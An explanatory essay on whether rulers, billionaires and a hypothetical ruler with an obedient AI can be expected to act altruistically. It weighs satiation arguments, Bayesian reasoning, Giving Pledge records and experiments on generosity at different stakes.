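# Whether powerful actors can be expected to act altruistically, and how to test it

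## The expectation and the grounds offered for it

Many people expect rulers, billionaires, governments and company heads to act for the good of others once they hold enough power, or once enough depends on what they do. The idea is at least as old as the benevolent despots of eighteenth-century political thought, and people now hope the same of philanthropists and technology founders. Most of the evidence comes from economics, psychology, political science and history. Direct debate about the idea is recent and mostly concerns the people who may one day control advanced AI.

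Suppose a head of government gains control of an AI system far more capable than any human, and the system obeys only her. Her machines do the farming, manufacturing and fighting, so she needs no workers, soldiers or voters. No rival can remove her. She owns many times what the world produces today, and could keep everyone else in comfort for a small fraction of it. Why would anyone expect her to do so?

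A powerful actor is more likely to help others when it requires little sacrifice, but only if she wants them to do well at least a little or has some other reason to provide for them. Treating these two motives as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

### Motive, conduct and stakes

An altruistic motive is wanting others to fare well for their own sake, not as a means to one's own ends. Beneficial conduct helps others, whatever its motive. If a president builds clinics because she would otherwise lose the next election, her conduct is beneficial, but the clinics are not evidence of an altruistic motive. A ruler who sincerely wants the peasants to prosper, but forces them to use a farming method that ruins the harvest, has an altruistic motive and still does harm.

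Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, notes in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023) that selfish people already have strong reasons to obey the law, and that a world where everyone is rich and spends on themselves is not obviously worse than one where they spend on each other. He worries about cases where self-interest and altruism lead to different actions. Many people, for example, dislike animal suffering but still eat meat, because their concern is real but too weak to outweigh what they would have to give up. Altruism in this sense is a matter of degree, so asking whether a leader "is altruistic" leaves out how strong the motive is.

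Much of the good conduct we see from powerful people happens under accountability, meaning that others can observe an actor's conduct and reward or punish it. The ruler in the example has secure power, meaning power that its holder cannot lose to rivals, subjects or law. Without accountability, her treatment of others depends on what she herself wants. Anyone who predicts her behaviour from that of elected presidents is therefore relying on cases in which fear of the voters explains an unknown share of the good conduct.

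What an altruistic motive is aimed at also matters. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, borrows a distinction from philosophy. Someone motivated to do good *de re* wants to do a particular thing, such as help the poor or fight racism. She may believe it is the best thing to do, but she would carry on unchanged if she learned that something else was better. Someone motivated *de dicto* wants to do whatever is best, and would change course if she learned she was wrong. A ruler motivated *de re* can therefore care about others and still not change course when shown a better option.

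The word "stakes" also needs care, because it can mean how much others stand to gain or lose, how much the actor stands to gain or lose, or how much the actor controls. When a billionaire decides whether to pay for a vaccine, the stakes are enormous for others but slight for him. A dictator facing a coup could lose his life. The ruler with the obedient AI controls nearly everything, and everyone else's fate depends on her, but she has almost nothing to fear. People who say that a leader will do the right thing "when the stakes are high enough" usually mean the stakes for others. In real crises, the actor's own stakes tend to rise at the same time and may give him a reason not to do the right thing. For example, a company head who comes to believe that his product could kill people is also the person who loses most by withdrawing it.

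### The level claim and the slope claim

The expectation contains two separate claims. The level claim is that powerful actors are altruistic enough to produce good results. The slope claim is that they become more altruistic as their power or the stakes rise.

The level claim and the slope claim can each be true without the other. Suppose everyone else can live well if the ruler devotes 1% of her resources to them. If she has always given 2% of her resources, the level claim is true of her, but the slope claim is false because her share has not risen with her power. If her share has risen from 0.1% to 0.5% as her power grew, the slope claim is true, but the level claim is false because she still gives too little for everyone to live well.

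The first ruler's case also shows how easily one can think altruism rises with wealth when it doesn't. Her gifts grow a thousandfold when her wealth does. Observers would reasonably describe her as giving more and more, although the weight she puts on other people has not changed.

How much altruism is enough depends on what counts as a good result. Keeping everybody fed, safe and free to leave is a low bar for someone with astronomical resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a much higher bar, a future that captures most of the achievable value, and argue that this is a narrow target. They accept a version of the slope claim, since they expect people to spend a larger share of their resources altruistically as they get richer, but they do not think this is a strong reason to expect that most resources will be spent that way. Two people who agree on every fact about the ruler's psychology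 could still disagree about the level claim if they have different standards for a good result.

### Who expects what

The main positions, from the most hopeful to the least:

- Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), argued in 2026 that secure power would tend to improve a basically decent person, and put the chance of good or very good results under a single lasting ruler at 90–99%.
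- Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful themselves, but report that "a surprising number of readers" of their drafts thought even a global dictatorship could well turn out mostly great.
- Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, moved in 2024 from mild optimism to worry.
- Barnett expects people to use obedient AI mostly for their own consumption, as they use their income now.
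- Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks it plausible that AI systems will live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would.

We can't tell from this how common the expectation is. Moorhouse and MacAskill give no count, and people who comment on drafts about the far future are an unusual group. Herd's optimism is also more guarded than it looks from the figure. He allows a 1–10% chance of a truly terrible ruler, would rather nobody built AI capable of seizing power until we understand it better, and defends a single ruler mainly as less dangerous than putting such AI into many hands.

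The disagreement is partly about whether people become more altruistic as they become safer or richer. Herd thinks people's character improves as they face less danger themselves. Barnett doubts that wealth has made people more altruistic than their ancestors, though he does not consider the matter settled. Dai's change of mind was more about whether the altruism we see is real.

### Four kinds of ground, and how each can fail

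The most natural ground is past conduct. A founder who has given money away for twenty years will probably go on doing so. But nearly all of such a record dates from a time when other people could reward or punish the actor, and a politician who needs allies has reason to be generous whether or not she cares about anyone. Dai was thinking of Mao Zedong, whom people took for a sincere idealist in his youth and who went on to massive abuses of power. Dai concluded that altruism may be a pretense that people keep up while it is useful and drop once they are secure. Mao's career alone can't establish this, because power may have changed him, or he may have stayed an idealist and been catastrophically wrong. Each explanation would imply something different about the next ruler. The record can also make us too pessimistic, since past tyrants lived in fear of rivals who would kill them, and a ruler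 without that fear might behave better.

The actor's own statements are weaker evidence, because anyone who wants support will profess concern for others. Even sincerity helps less than one might hope. *Power shapes power construal*, a report of three psychological studies, describes a "powerful people prosocial gloss": people in powerful conditions tended to describe power as a means of serving others. The paper attributes this tendency to psychological entitlement, roughly the sense that one deserves more than other people do. If this is right, a leader may fully believe that her power serves others, and that belief may come partly from a trait we would not want in her. Statements are better evidence when they commit the speaker to something specific that others can check later.

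Another ground is judgement of character. People who have worked with a leader for years know things about her that no public record contains. But they have usually also depended on her, and that seems to influence their judgement. *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2015) reports a series of experiments that varied how much power participants had relative to a partner. Eller College of Management's *More Power Means Less Trust* (2015), a university account of the work, describes two of the set-ups. In one, participants negotiated the sale of a mobile phone, with rewards that depended on the contract they reached. In the other, a participant could keep a sum of money or hand it to an unknown partner. The sum tripled if handed over, and the partner could then split it evenly or keep it all.

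In all four studies the weaker party trusted more, although a calculating participant in that position ought to trust less, because a partner who hardly needs the relationship has little reason to honour it. The fourth study separated beliefs about the partner's ability, integrity and kindness, and only the belief in his kindness accounted for the extra trust. Schilke and colleagues propose that low power makes people hope, and that hope leads them to see the partner as more benevolent and therefore to trust him. This is a fairly pure form of wishful thinking, and a ruler's subjects are in the position that produces it.

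I would not put too much weight on brief exchanges with partners whom the participants in some cases only supposedly met.

 
The experiments show how trust arises, and leave open whether it was misplaced.

Dependence on a powerful party can distort people's judgement, but not always in that party's favour. Van der Toorn, in *The legitimation of inequality*, summarises an experiment conducted with Tom Tyler and John Jost. Participants who depended heavily on an authority judged the same outcomes more favourably than those who depended on it little, and perceived legitimacy accounted for the difference. In a later survey experiment, however, 2,677 people in five European countries read about a government handing out aid after a flood, and dependence was associated with lower perceived legitimacy.

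The remaining ground is inference from a mechanism, which argues from a general cause and requires little knowledge of the particular person. The best-known example starts from satiation, the point at which more resources for oneself add little to one's own satisfaction. On this argument, a ruler who reaches that point and still cares slightly about others will spend the rest of her resources on them. Such an argument can fail because the cause is absent, too weak, or overridden by something else. The ruler may, for example, want positional goods, which people value for having more of them than others do, so no amount is enough while a rival has more. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some people might want ever more galaxies or shrines to themselves, even without a rival.

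Arguments from mechanism also make it especially easy for people to project their own values onto others. Someone who would give away most of a vast fortune may struggle to imagine what else a person could do with it. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, Dai wrote that he expected selfish desires to be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was much richer, then added that "it might just be my imagination failing me". Barnett warns against wishful thinking, since it may one day be possible to prevent suffering without sacrificing selfish interests, but that doesn't guarantee it will happen.

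People seem to expect generosity by default, even when they know little about the giver. In a dictator game, one person divides money with another who has no say. Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez (2017), in *Humans expect generosity*, asked people to predict what the dividers would do, and varied the predictors' role, the social distance between the players and the sums involved. People seldom predicted that the divider would give nothing. This is reasonable, since many dividers do give something. But the sums were limited to what experimenters could afford, and expecting someone to give more than nothing is much weaker than the level claim.

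### How far an observation should move the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes the weakness of some of these grounds easier to see. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the actor has altruistic motives ÷ its probability if she does not)

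Suppose the prior probability that an actor has altruistic motives, before any observation, is 30%. The odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The actor makes a large public donation. Suppose an actor with altruistic motives would do this with probability 0.9, and one without them would do it for the good press with probability 0.6. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.5, raises them to 0.64, which is a probability of about 39%.

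Suppose instead that the observer learns the actor did something costly for others and took care to hide it. An altruistic actor might do this with probability 0.6, and any other with probability 0.05. The ratio is 12, so the odds rise to 5.1 and the probability that the actor is altruistic rises to about 84%. Altruists are less likely to perform the hidden act than to make the public donation, but the hidden act is much better evidence because hardly anyone else would do it. Such an observation is a discriminating test, meaning that it is much more likely if the actor has altruistic motives than if the actor is responding to incentives.

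The table adds three variations, all from the same 30% prior and all with invented figures.

| Observation | Probability if altruistic | Probability if not | Ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public donation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| No public donation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Statement of concern for others | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 31% |
| Costly hidden act | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 84% |
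| "Hidden" act that usually leaks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 39% |

With these numbers, an observer learns more from the absence of a donation than from a donation. A hidden act loses most of its value as evidence if such acts tend to reach the newspapers, because an actor who expects publicity has the usual incentive to perform them.

If each public donation multiplies the odds that an actor is altruistic by 1.5, ten donations would raise the estimate from 30% to about 96%. That calculation is valid only if the donations are independent of each other once we know whether the actor is altruistic. If the same desire for good press explains all ten, the later donations add very little evidence.

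Even the 84% is only the probability that the actor has altruistic motives at all. It does not measure how strong they are relative to her other wishes, which the level claim requires, or whether they would last once her power was secure. For the slope claim, an observer would need to compare conduct at two or more levels of the same kind of stakes, with accountability unchanged.

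## Whether the very rich run out of things to want for themselves

If the satiation argument is right, a ruler could give away a growing share of her wealth as she gets richer without any change in her character, as long as she tires of spending on herself sooner than she tires of spending on others. A tenth house adds less to her life than the first did, while the ten-thousandth vaccinated child gains as much as the first. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people's wants follow this pattern, and a little algebra shows why the pattern matters so much.

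### The satiation argument as a calculation

Call the actor's wealth W. She spends an amount c on herself and gives away the rest, W − c. Suppose she chooses c to make this sum as large as possible:

a·log(c) + b·(W − c)

Here a is the strength of her private wants and b is the strength of her concern for others. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of her private spending adds the same satisfaction, so going from $1 million to $2 million pleases her as much as going from $2 million to $4 million. In this version, each dollar she gives adds b to her satisfaction, however many she has already given.

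To find the best split, compare what one more dollar does in each use. If she spends it on herself it adds a/c, which shrinks as c grows. If she gives it away it always adds b. She therefore goes on spending on herself until a/c has fallen to b, which happens at c = a/b, and gives away everything beyond that. If her whole fortune is smaller than a/b, she never reaches the stopping point and gives nothing. Above it, the share she gives is

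1 − (a/b) ÷ W

If a/b is $10 million, she gives away none of a $10 million fortune, 90% of a $100 million fortune, and 99.9% of a $10 billion fortune.

Once she is very rich, the strength of her altruism has little effect on the share she gives. If she has $1 billion, halving her concern for others raises her private spending from $10 million to $20 million and lowers the share she gives from 99% to 98%. Someone with $100 billion who cares a thousand times less than she does still gives away 90%. The argument appeals to people who think about astronomical wealth because it implies that even weakly altruistic people will give most of their money away, though they have to become richer first.

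Both a and b stay fixed throughout. The slope claim is true if we measure altruism by the share given, even though the ruler cares about other people exactly as much as she did when she was poor.

### How much depends on the shape of her wants

Suppose instead that her concern for others fades as quickly as her private wants do, so that she maximises a·log(c) + b·log(W − c). She then chooses c so that a/c = b/(W − c), which means she gives away b/(a + b) of her wealth however rich she is. If her private wants are 19 times as strong as her concern for others, she gives 5% whether she has $10 million or $10 trillion.

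In a middle case, her concern for others fades, but more slowly than her private wants. A square root can represent this. If she maximises a·log(c) + 2b·√(W − c), the last dollar she gives adds b/√(W − c), and her best gift is c² ÷ (a/b)². As her wealth rises, she spends more on herself and gives more, but her giving grows faster. The table sets (a/b)² at $1 billion for this case. All the preferences in the table are invented.

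| Wealth | Share given if concern for others never fades | Share given if it fades slowly | Share given if it fades as fast as private wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| $100 million | 90% | 8% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| $10 billion | 99.9% | 73% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 99.99% | 90% | 5% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume only that altruistic wants typically fade more slowly than selfish ones, with no fading as the limiting case. The middle column is therefore as fair a reading of their argument as the more dramatic column beside it. Which column fits a real person depends partly on what they care about. Someone who wants to rid the world of malaria has nothing left to spend on that goal once malaria is gone, whereas someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could spend any sum.

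A private want may also stay just as strong however much she spends on it. Suppose the first formula includes one such want, which gives her the same satisfaction, d, for every dollar. If d is even slightly smaller than b, she spends nothing on this want and still gives away everything beyond $10 million, because giving a dollar away always pleases her more. If d is even slightly larger than b, she never gives anything, however rich she is. Whether she gives at very high levels of wealth therefore depends on which of the two numbers is larger, and nobody has measured either.

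Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people collecting galaxies and shrines. They also suggest that someone might find 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as good as 1,000. Nobody can buy such things today, so even if we found that today's billionaires had run out of things to buy, we would not know whether they would turn down another thousand years of bliss.

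Rivalry reduces the ruler's giving only if a rival's spending strengthens her desire to spend the next dollar on herself. Suppose her satisfaction depends on how her spending compares with a rival's spending r, so that a·log(c/r) replaces a·log(c). Since log(c/r) equals log(c) − log(r), and she cannot change r, a richer rival makes her unhappier but leaves her stopping point at a/b. If her private wants instead strengthen in proportion to r, so does her stopping point, and she may give the same share as before when both fortunes grow a thousandfold.

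Positional wants should therefore be a bigger obstacle to altruism among a dozen very rich people than for a single ruler with an obedient AI. She already has more than anyone else and can stay ahead while spending little.

Even when people run out of things to want for themselves, they may not spend the rest of their money altruistically. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the argument is a good one only for a narrower conclusion, that most resources will go to whichever wants fade most slowly. Those wants could be ideological. For example, no fortune could fully satisfy a ruler who wants her religion practised on every habitable planet, and she may sincerely regard everything she spends on it as a gift.

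### Dai and Barnett on what people do with more money

Dai argued for satiation by asking why, if each person owned something like a significant fraction of a solar system, under 1% of those resources couldn't meet 99% of their selfish desires. He said a plausible story about what else they would buy would probably change his mind a lot. He did worry about status symbols, which he tends to treat as separate from selfish consumption.

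Barnett replied that people today are many times richer than their ancestors, yet they don't obviously give a larger fraction of their income to charity. If people ran out of selfish wants as they got richer, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

Dai answered that most people have not yet run out of things to buy, but many billionaires have. He was fairly sure that billionaires consume a much smaller percentage of their income than the average person.

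The algebra supports Dai on the first point. In the version where concern for others never fades, people give nothing until they reach the stopping point, so even centuries of growth below it would not make them more generous. But that version also implies that ordinary people give nothing, and they do give something. Their concern for others must be strong enough to compete with rent and food for the first few dollars and then weaken quickly, which looks more like the right-hand columns of the table.

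Dai's point about billionaires is not enough to support his argument. A man who spends 2% of his income on himself and reinvests the rest has given nothing away. His low consumption shows only that he has run out of things to consume. He may still want control of his company, a larger fortune than his neighbour's or an inheritance for his children.

### Ordinary households

Barnett's evidence is that American households devote 3.1% of their spending to voluntary gifts and charity. He attributes this figure to the median household, but it comes from a chart on the blog Engaging Data that used official statistics, which are means. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2019), households spent an average of $60,815 in the year to June 2018, including $1,840 in cash contributions. That is 3.0% of spending, or 2.4% of pre-tax income.

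A few generous households pull the mean up, so the median household probably gives less than 3%. This correction makes Barnett's point slightly stronger.

The same release shows average income rising 4.3% from the year before while contributions fell 11.9%. One year's change proves very little, but it does show that giving does not automatically rise with income.

### Experiments with wealthy people

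Comparing how much rich and poor people give can mislead, because $100 is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person, so a larger gift may not reflect greater concern for others. *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) avoided this problem with an experiment that used the post.

The experimenters chose 180 rich and 180 poor households in a medium-sized Dutch city. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and the poor ones €27,237. Wearing the mail company's uniform, the experimenters put a letter addressed to somebody else into each mailbox, as if it had been misdelivered. The recipients could see through the envelope that it held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank-transfer card, worth €5 or €20. Only the grandson could use the transfer card, so recipients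 gained nothing by keeping the card. Forwarding the letter took about three minutes, and the recipients didn't know they were being watched.

| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 76.7% | 27.8% |
| Bank-transfer card | 85.6% | 47.8% |
| All letters | 81% | 38% |

Financial need explains part of the gap in return rates between rich and poor households. Poor households became about eight percentage points less likely to return a card with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After accounting for this and for the distance to the nearest mailbox, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a card.

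The researchers also checked whether poor households found it harder to post a letter. They offered €20 to households that posted an enclosed envelope, and 69% of rich and 60% of poor households did so. Rich households were less willing to post a letter to earn €20 for themselves than to help a stranger receive his grandfather's money, which is roughly what one would expect if another €20 hardly matters to them.

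This is good evidence against the idea that wealthy people care less about strangers, but much weaker evidence that becoming wealthy makes anyone care more. The rich households probably also differed from the poor ones in education and social position, and Andreoni and colleagues say that they cannot separate these causes. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a lost-letter study of city suburbs, suggests that the distinction matters, because helping rose with residents' education and occupation but not consistently with their economic resources. If education explains the difference, a founder whose fortune grows a hundredfold may not become any more helpful.

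The wider literature is split. Psychological studies by Piff and colleagues in 2010 and 2012 linked higher social class to less generosity and less ethical behaviour, but Andreoni and colleagues cite two later failed attempts to replicate the 2012 findings. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* lists possible reasons for the conflict, including differences in country, in the kind of help studied and in whether other people could see it. The kind of help seems to matter a good deal. PsyPost reports a study in which people of higher status were more generous with money and less generous with time. Satiation would produce this pattern without any difference in altruism, because rich people have more money than others but no more time.

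Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) studied people with at least €1 million in the bank. Some played a dictator game with a low-income partner. Others played an ultimatum game, in which the partner can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. A selfish player has reason to be generous only in the ultimatum game, yet the millionaires gave more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. They also gave more than participants in any previous study.

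Fear of refusal can't explain that. Satiation might, since the sums an experiment can afford mean almost nothing to a millionaire. But each of these people could have given a poor stranger the same amount of their own money the day before, at the same small cost. Being asked, or being handed money for the purpose, seems to have made them more generous than spare wealth alone had.

A cleaner test would assign wealth at random, as a lottery does, so that winners and losers are otherwise alike. *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* describes a laboratory version. Dictators whose budget doubled through good luck gave away about 37% of it, compared with about 27% for those whose budget stayed the same, which is consistent with satiation. But dictators who lost about half their budget also gave about 27%, and if satiation explained the results, they should have given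 a smaller share than those who lost nothing.

The more likely explanation is that winners did not feel they had earned the extra money. The same paper contrasts its result with experiments in which strengthening people's sense of entitlement or ownership lowered their offers. Lottery winners may therefore be a poor guide to founders and rulers, most of whom believe they earned what they have.

### What billionaires give

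If people commonly stopped wanting more for themselves at $10 million, billionaires would have given away nearly everything long ago. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, and Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 0.3% of their wealth. A real return of 5% would bring them $800 billion a year without touching the principal, and their giving is about 6% of that income.

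A rough comparison with ordinary households shows how slowly the share of income given away rises with income. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate of more than 3,400 billionaires worldwide. On these assumptions, their average income is about $235 million, some 3,000 times that of the average American household, while the share they give is 2.6 times as large (6.25% against 2.4%).

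Moorhouse and MacAskill think this weakly suggests that even vastly greater wealth would not much increase the altruistic share of spending. In a summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that billionaires give barely a greater fraction than the middle class.

"Weakly" seems right, because the numbers can also be read more hopefully. If the share of income given kept rising at the same pace, multiplying by 2.6 for every 3,000-fold increase in income, people a million times richer than today's billionaires would give about a third of their income, and people a billion times richer about 73%. This extrapolation should not persuade anybody, because it relies on a line through two points that mix American households with the world's billionaires. But the pessimistic forecast extrapolates just as far from the same two points.

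The figures are better evidence against quick satiation, but they hide enormous differences between people. MacKenzie Scott and Jeff Bezos were once married, and both are rich because of Amazon. Angelo reports that Scott gave away $7.2 billion in 2025 alone, more than Forbes estimates Bezos has given in his lifetime. Lake (2026), in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*, reports that Soros has given away more of his fortune than the billionaires who publicly promised to give away most of theirs. For predicting what a single ruler would do, this spread matters at least as much as the average.

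Giving also doesn't rise steadily from year to year. The wealthiest Americans gave $22.4 billion in 2025, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy figures that Angelo cites, which was 35% more than in 2024 but 42% less than the 2021 total of $38.9 billion.

### The Giving Pledge

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, is close to a public test of the satiation argument. Its signatories promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. For someone with $10 billion, half is far less than the first column of the table implies, so the promise should be easy to keep.

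*Giving Pledge at 15* (Institute for Policy Studies, 2025) followed the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year. Thirty-two of them are still billionaires, and their combined wealth has grown by 283% to $908 billion. Laura and John Arnold are the only living original signatories who have given away half their fortune. The original group has given about $206 billion, 80% of it to private foundations.

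The giving looks generous compared with what these families had when they signed, but not compared with what they have gained since. Growth of 283% means the 32 were worth about $237 billion when they signed, and the whole original group's gifts equal nearly nine-tenths of that. But the satiation argument is about additional dollars. Someone who was already satisfied in 2010 would have given away everything she gained afterwards. The 32 have added about $671 billion to their fortunes. Even if we credit them with every gift the whole original group made, they have given away less than a quarter of their gains.

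The Institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth and criticises the Pledge. The Pledge's organisers told Fortune (2025) that the Institute's report relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The complaint about incomplete data may be fair, since all of these totals are estimates, but the one about omitted gifts does not seem to apply to the figures above. The $206 billion includes gifts to foundations, and the Institute credits the Arnolds with keeping their promise although they gave mostly to their own.

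A donor who puts $1 billion into a private foundation gives up the ability to spend it on herself, but she can usually still influence how it is used. A billionaire may have all the personal consumption she wants and still want much more power to decide things.

Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder, has urged about a dozen signatories of the Giving Pledge to withdraw, according to Shibu (2026), in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows*. Angelo reports that Thiel told Elon Musk that Musk's wealth would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Bill Gates. This objection assumes that Musk cares who directs the money, and it would make no sense to someone who cared only about having more for himself.

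By March 2026 signatories were taking their names off the list, according to a New York Times report that The Washington Times (2026) relayed in a hostile commentary. New signatures had already become rare, with four in 2024 and 14 in 2025. When Wired asked French Gates whether the signatories had given enough, she said they had not. Buffett still calls the Pledge "quite a success", and its interim lead, Taryn Jensen, told Angelo that many signatories have already met their commitments. Her claim covers more than 250 signatories, so it is compatible with the Institute's, which counted only one couple among the living original signatories who had done so.

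Many rich people signed the Giving Pledge when it was new and admired, but new signings largely stopped when the admiration faded, even though fortunes kept growing. This suggests that reputation had much to do with signing. If people had signed mainly because they had run out of things to want for themselves, more should have signed as fortunes grew. The pattern is weaker evidence about why people give, since Soros has committed $32 billion to philanthropy without signing.

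### Whether the rich are waiting until they die

A defender of the satiation argument can reply that all of these figures measure giving too early. A founder who expects her shares to grow by 9% a year can give far more in thirty years than she can now, and selling them today might make her lose control of the company. If she gives little each year because she plans to give later, we should count what she has given away by the end of her life.

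This is a reasonable reply, and it would explain why billionaires' consumption and giving are both low relative to their income. We can check it. If it is right, people who publicly promised to give away half their wealth and have since died should have given at least half.

The Institute for Policy Studies counts 22 Giving Pledge signatories who have died, of whom eight gave away at least half their wealth, either while living or through their estates. Only one, Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before his death. The other 14 may still have given large sums, and the sample is small. But all 22 had publicly promised to give at least half, and billionaires who made no such promise seem unlikely to do better on average.

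Even people who sincerely intend to give away their fortunes can run into practical problems. Angelo quotes Buffett's admission that the grand philanthropic plans he first considered "did not prove feasible". Giving away tens of billions of dollars well is hard work, and someone who leaves it until the last years of her life may not finish.

Gifts at death are also weak evidence of how much a person would sacrifice for others, because she can no longer spend the money on herself. A large bequest to charity shows that she preferred it to making her children even richer, and a slight concern for strangers may be enough for that. Feeney's gifts are much stronger evidence, because he could have kept the money and enjoyed it.

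The reply is weakest for the people the argument is meant to reassure us about. Today's billionaires expect to die within a few decades, and no fortune can buy them another century, so they must eventually part with their money. A ruler with technology that kept her alive indefinitely would have no such deadline. She could postpone giving forever without deciding against it, and she could spend her wealth on more years of life.

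## Whether people give more when more is at stake

The most direct way to test the slope claim is to offer people the same choice with a small sum and with a large one. Economists have done this for decades, partly because they worried that students' choices over $10 reveal little about how people handle large sums. They usually assign the sums themselves, so a difference in behavior comes from the sum and not from the kind of person who tends to control more money.

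In most of these experiments, all three kinds of stakes rise together. Someone who divides $1,000 instead of $10 controls a hundred times as much money, but she also has a hundred times as much to lose, and the other person has a hundred times as much to gain.

### The price of generosity and the discomfort of keeping

Giving away half of $10 costs $5, and giving away half of $1,000 costs $500. The larger gift also does more good, and keeping the larger sum may feel worse. Whether people treat others better or worse as the sum grows depends on whether the cost of giving grows faster than these two reasons to give.

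Suppose a person can keep a sum x or let somebody else have it. She values a dollar in his pocket as much as k dollars in her own, and keeping the money causes her discomfort that she would pay g dollars to avoid. She lets him have it if

k·x + g > x

If k is 0.2 and g is $40, she gives up any sum below $50 and keeps anything larger. A bigger gift does more good, but each extra dollar she gives up brings her only 20 cents' worth of satisfaction.

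The result changes if her discomfort grows with the sum. If she feels 90 cents' worth of discomfort for every dollar she keeps, the left side is always 1.1 times x, so she gives up the money whatever the amount. The result also changes if he gains more than she loses. If each dollar she gave up did him ten dollars' worth of good, her concern for him would make giving that dollar worth $2 to her, and she would give even if keeping the money caused her no discomfort.

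Her concern for others, k, is 0.2 in all these cases. People may therefore behave better or worse as the sum grows without becoming more or less altruistic.

### Dividing a windfall

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) provides the broadest evidence, combining 31 experimental results from 3,233 participants. It excludes experiments that used imaginary money or had people divide money they had earned.

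In dictator games, people gave a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger. The difference was 0.145 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's gifts vary. If gifts followed a bell curve, a random person with the small sum would give a larger share than a random person with the large sum about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In ultimatum games, where the partner can refuse the offer, the difference was close to zero (0.017). Larney and colleagues suggest that people making offers fear refusal more when they have more to lose, which offsets the higher cost of being generous.

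The small average effect is not very reassuring, because most of the experiments barely raised the stakes. In the median dictator study, the large sum was $20, 4.5 times the small one. The effect tended to grow with the ratio between the sums. A line fitted to the results predicts a medium-sized effect of 0.44 for a hundredfold increase. The predicted effect reaches 0.8, conventionally considered large, only when the increase is about 3,000 times. These predictions are uncertain, because the line is fitted to 18 results that scatter widely around it.

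Whether a sum is large also depends on who receives it. *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes in an Online Dictator Game* (Raihani, Mace and Lamba, 2013) reports an experiment in which people were given up to $10 to divide. Players in India were less generous with $10 than with smaller sums, while the generosity of players in the United States hardly changed.

Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, raised the stakes much further. They asked Spanish students what share of a lottery prize they would give to charity, and the students had to commit before they knew whether they had won. The largest prize was about a month's income for people their age.

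| Prize | Students | Average gift | Share given | Students who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 177 | €2.40 | 48% | 21% |
| €100 | 168 | €26.19 | 26% | 35% |
| €1,000 | 171 | €219.88 | 22% | 18% |

The prize grew 200-fold and the average gift 92-fold, so students with the large prize gave far more in euros but less than half as large a share. The biggest change was in the proportion of students who gave away everything, which fell by about 30 percentage points between the smallest and largest prizes, to 2%. About 10% split the prize equally at every level. Many people seem willing to give everything only when the prize is small, whereas a few seem to follow a rule of equal shares even when it is large.

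The students attended a Jesuit university and mostly gave to a Jesuit charity. They didn't know how likely they were to win, and promising part of an uncertain prize is probably easier than giving away money they already had. The experimenters ran the €100 version online during the first week of Spain's Covid lockdown, and they can't explain why so many students in that version gave nothing.

The falling share counts against the idea that people naturally become more generous as the sums grow. It does not refute the satiation argument, because even €1,000 is far too little to satisfy anyone's private wants. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013) reports a questionnaire in which 524 biology students said how they would divide amounts from about $1 to $10,000. The shares they offered also fell as the amounts rose, though the students did not have to give away any real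 money.

### Ten thousand dollars to spend

In a study by Dwyer and colleagues, *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023), two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity.

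The researchers asked half the recipients to post their spending decisions on Twitter and the other half to keep them private. They had predicted that publicity would increase generosity, but the two groups spent similar amounts on others. A desire for public approval is therefore a less likely explanation for their generosity, although the private group still knew that researchers were studying them.

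The rules made giving money away a smaller sacrifice than it would normally be. Big Think reports that people had to spend all the money within three months, and My Modern Met's *Scientists Gave People $10,000 To Study How Generous They Would Be* adds that they could not save or invest it. Someone who would have paid off her mortgage or saved the money for old age had to find another use for it. The researchers also recruited people through the social media channels of TED, the conference organisation, whose followers may be unusually public-spirited.

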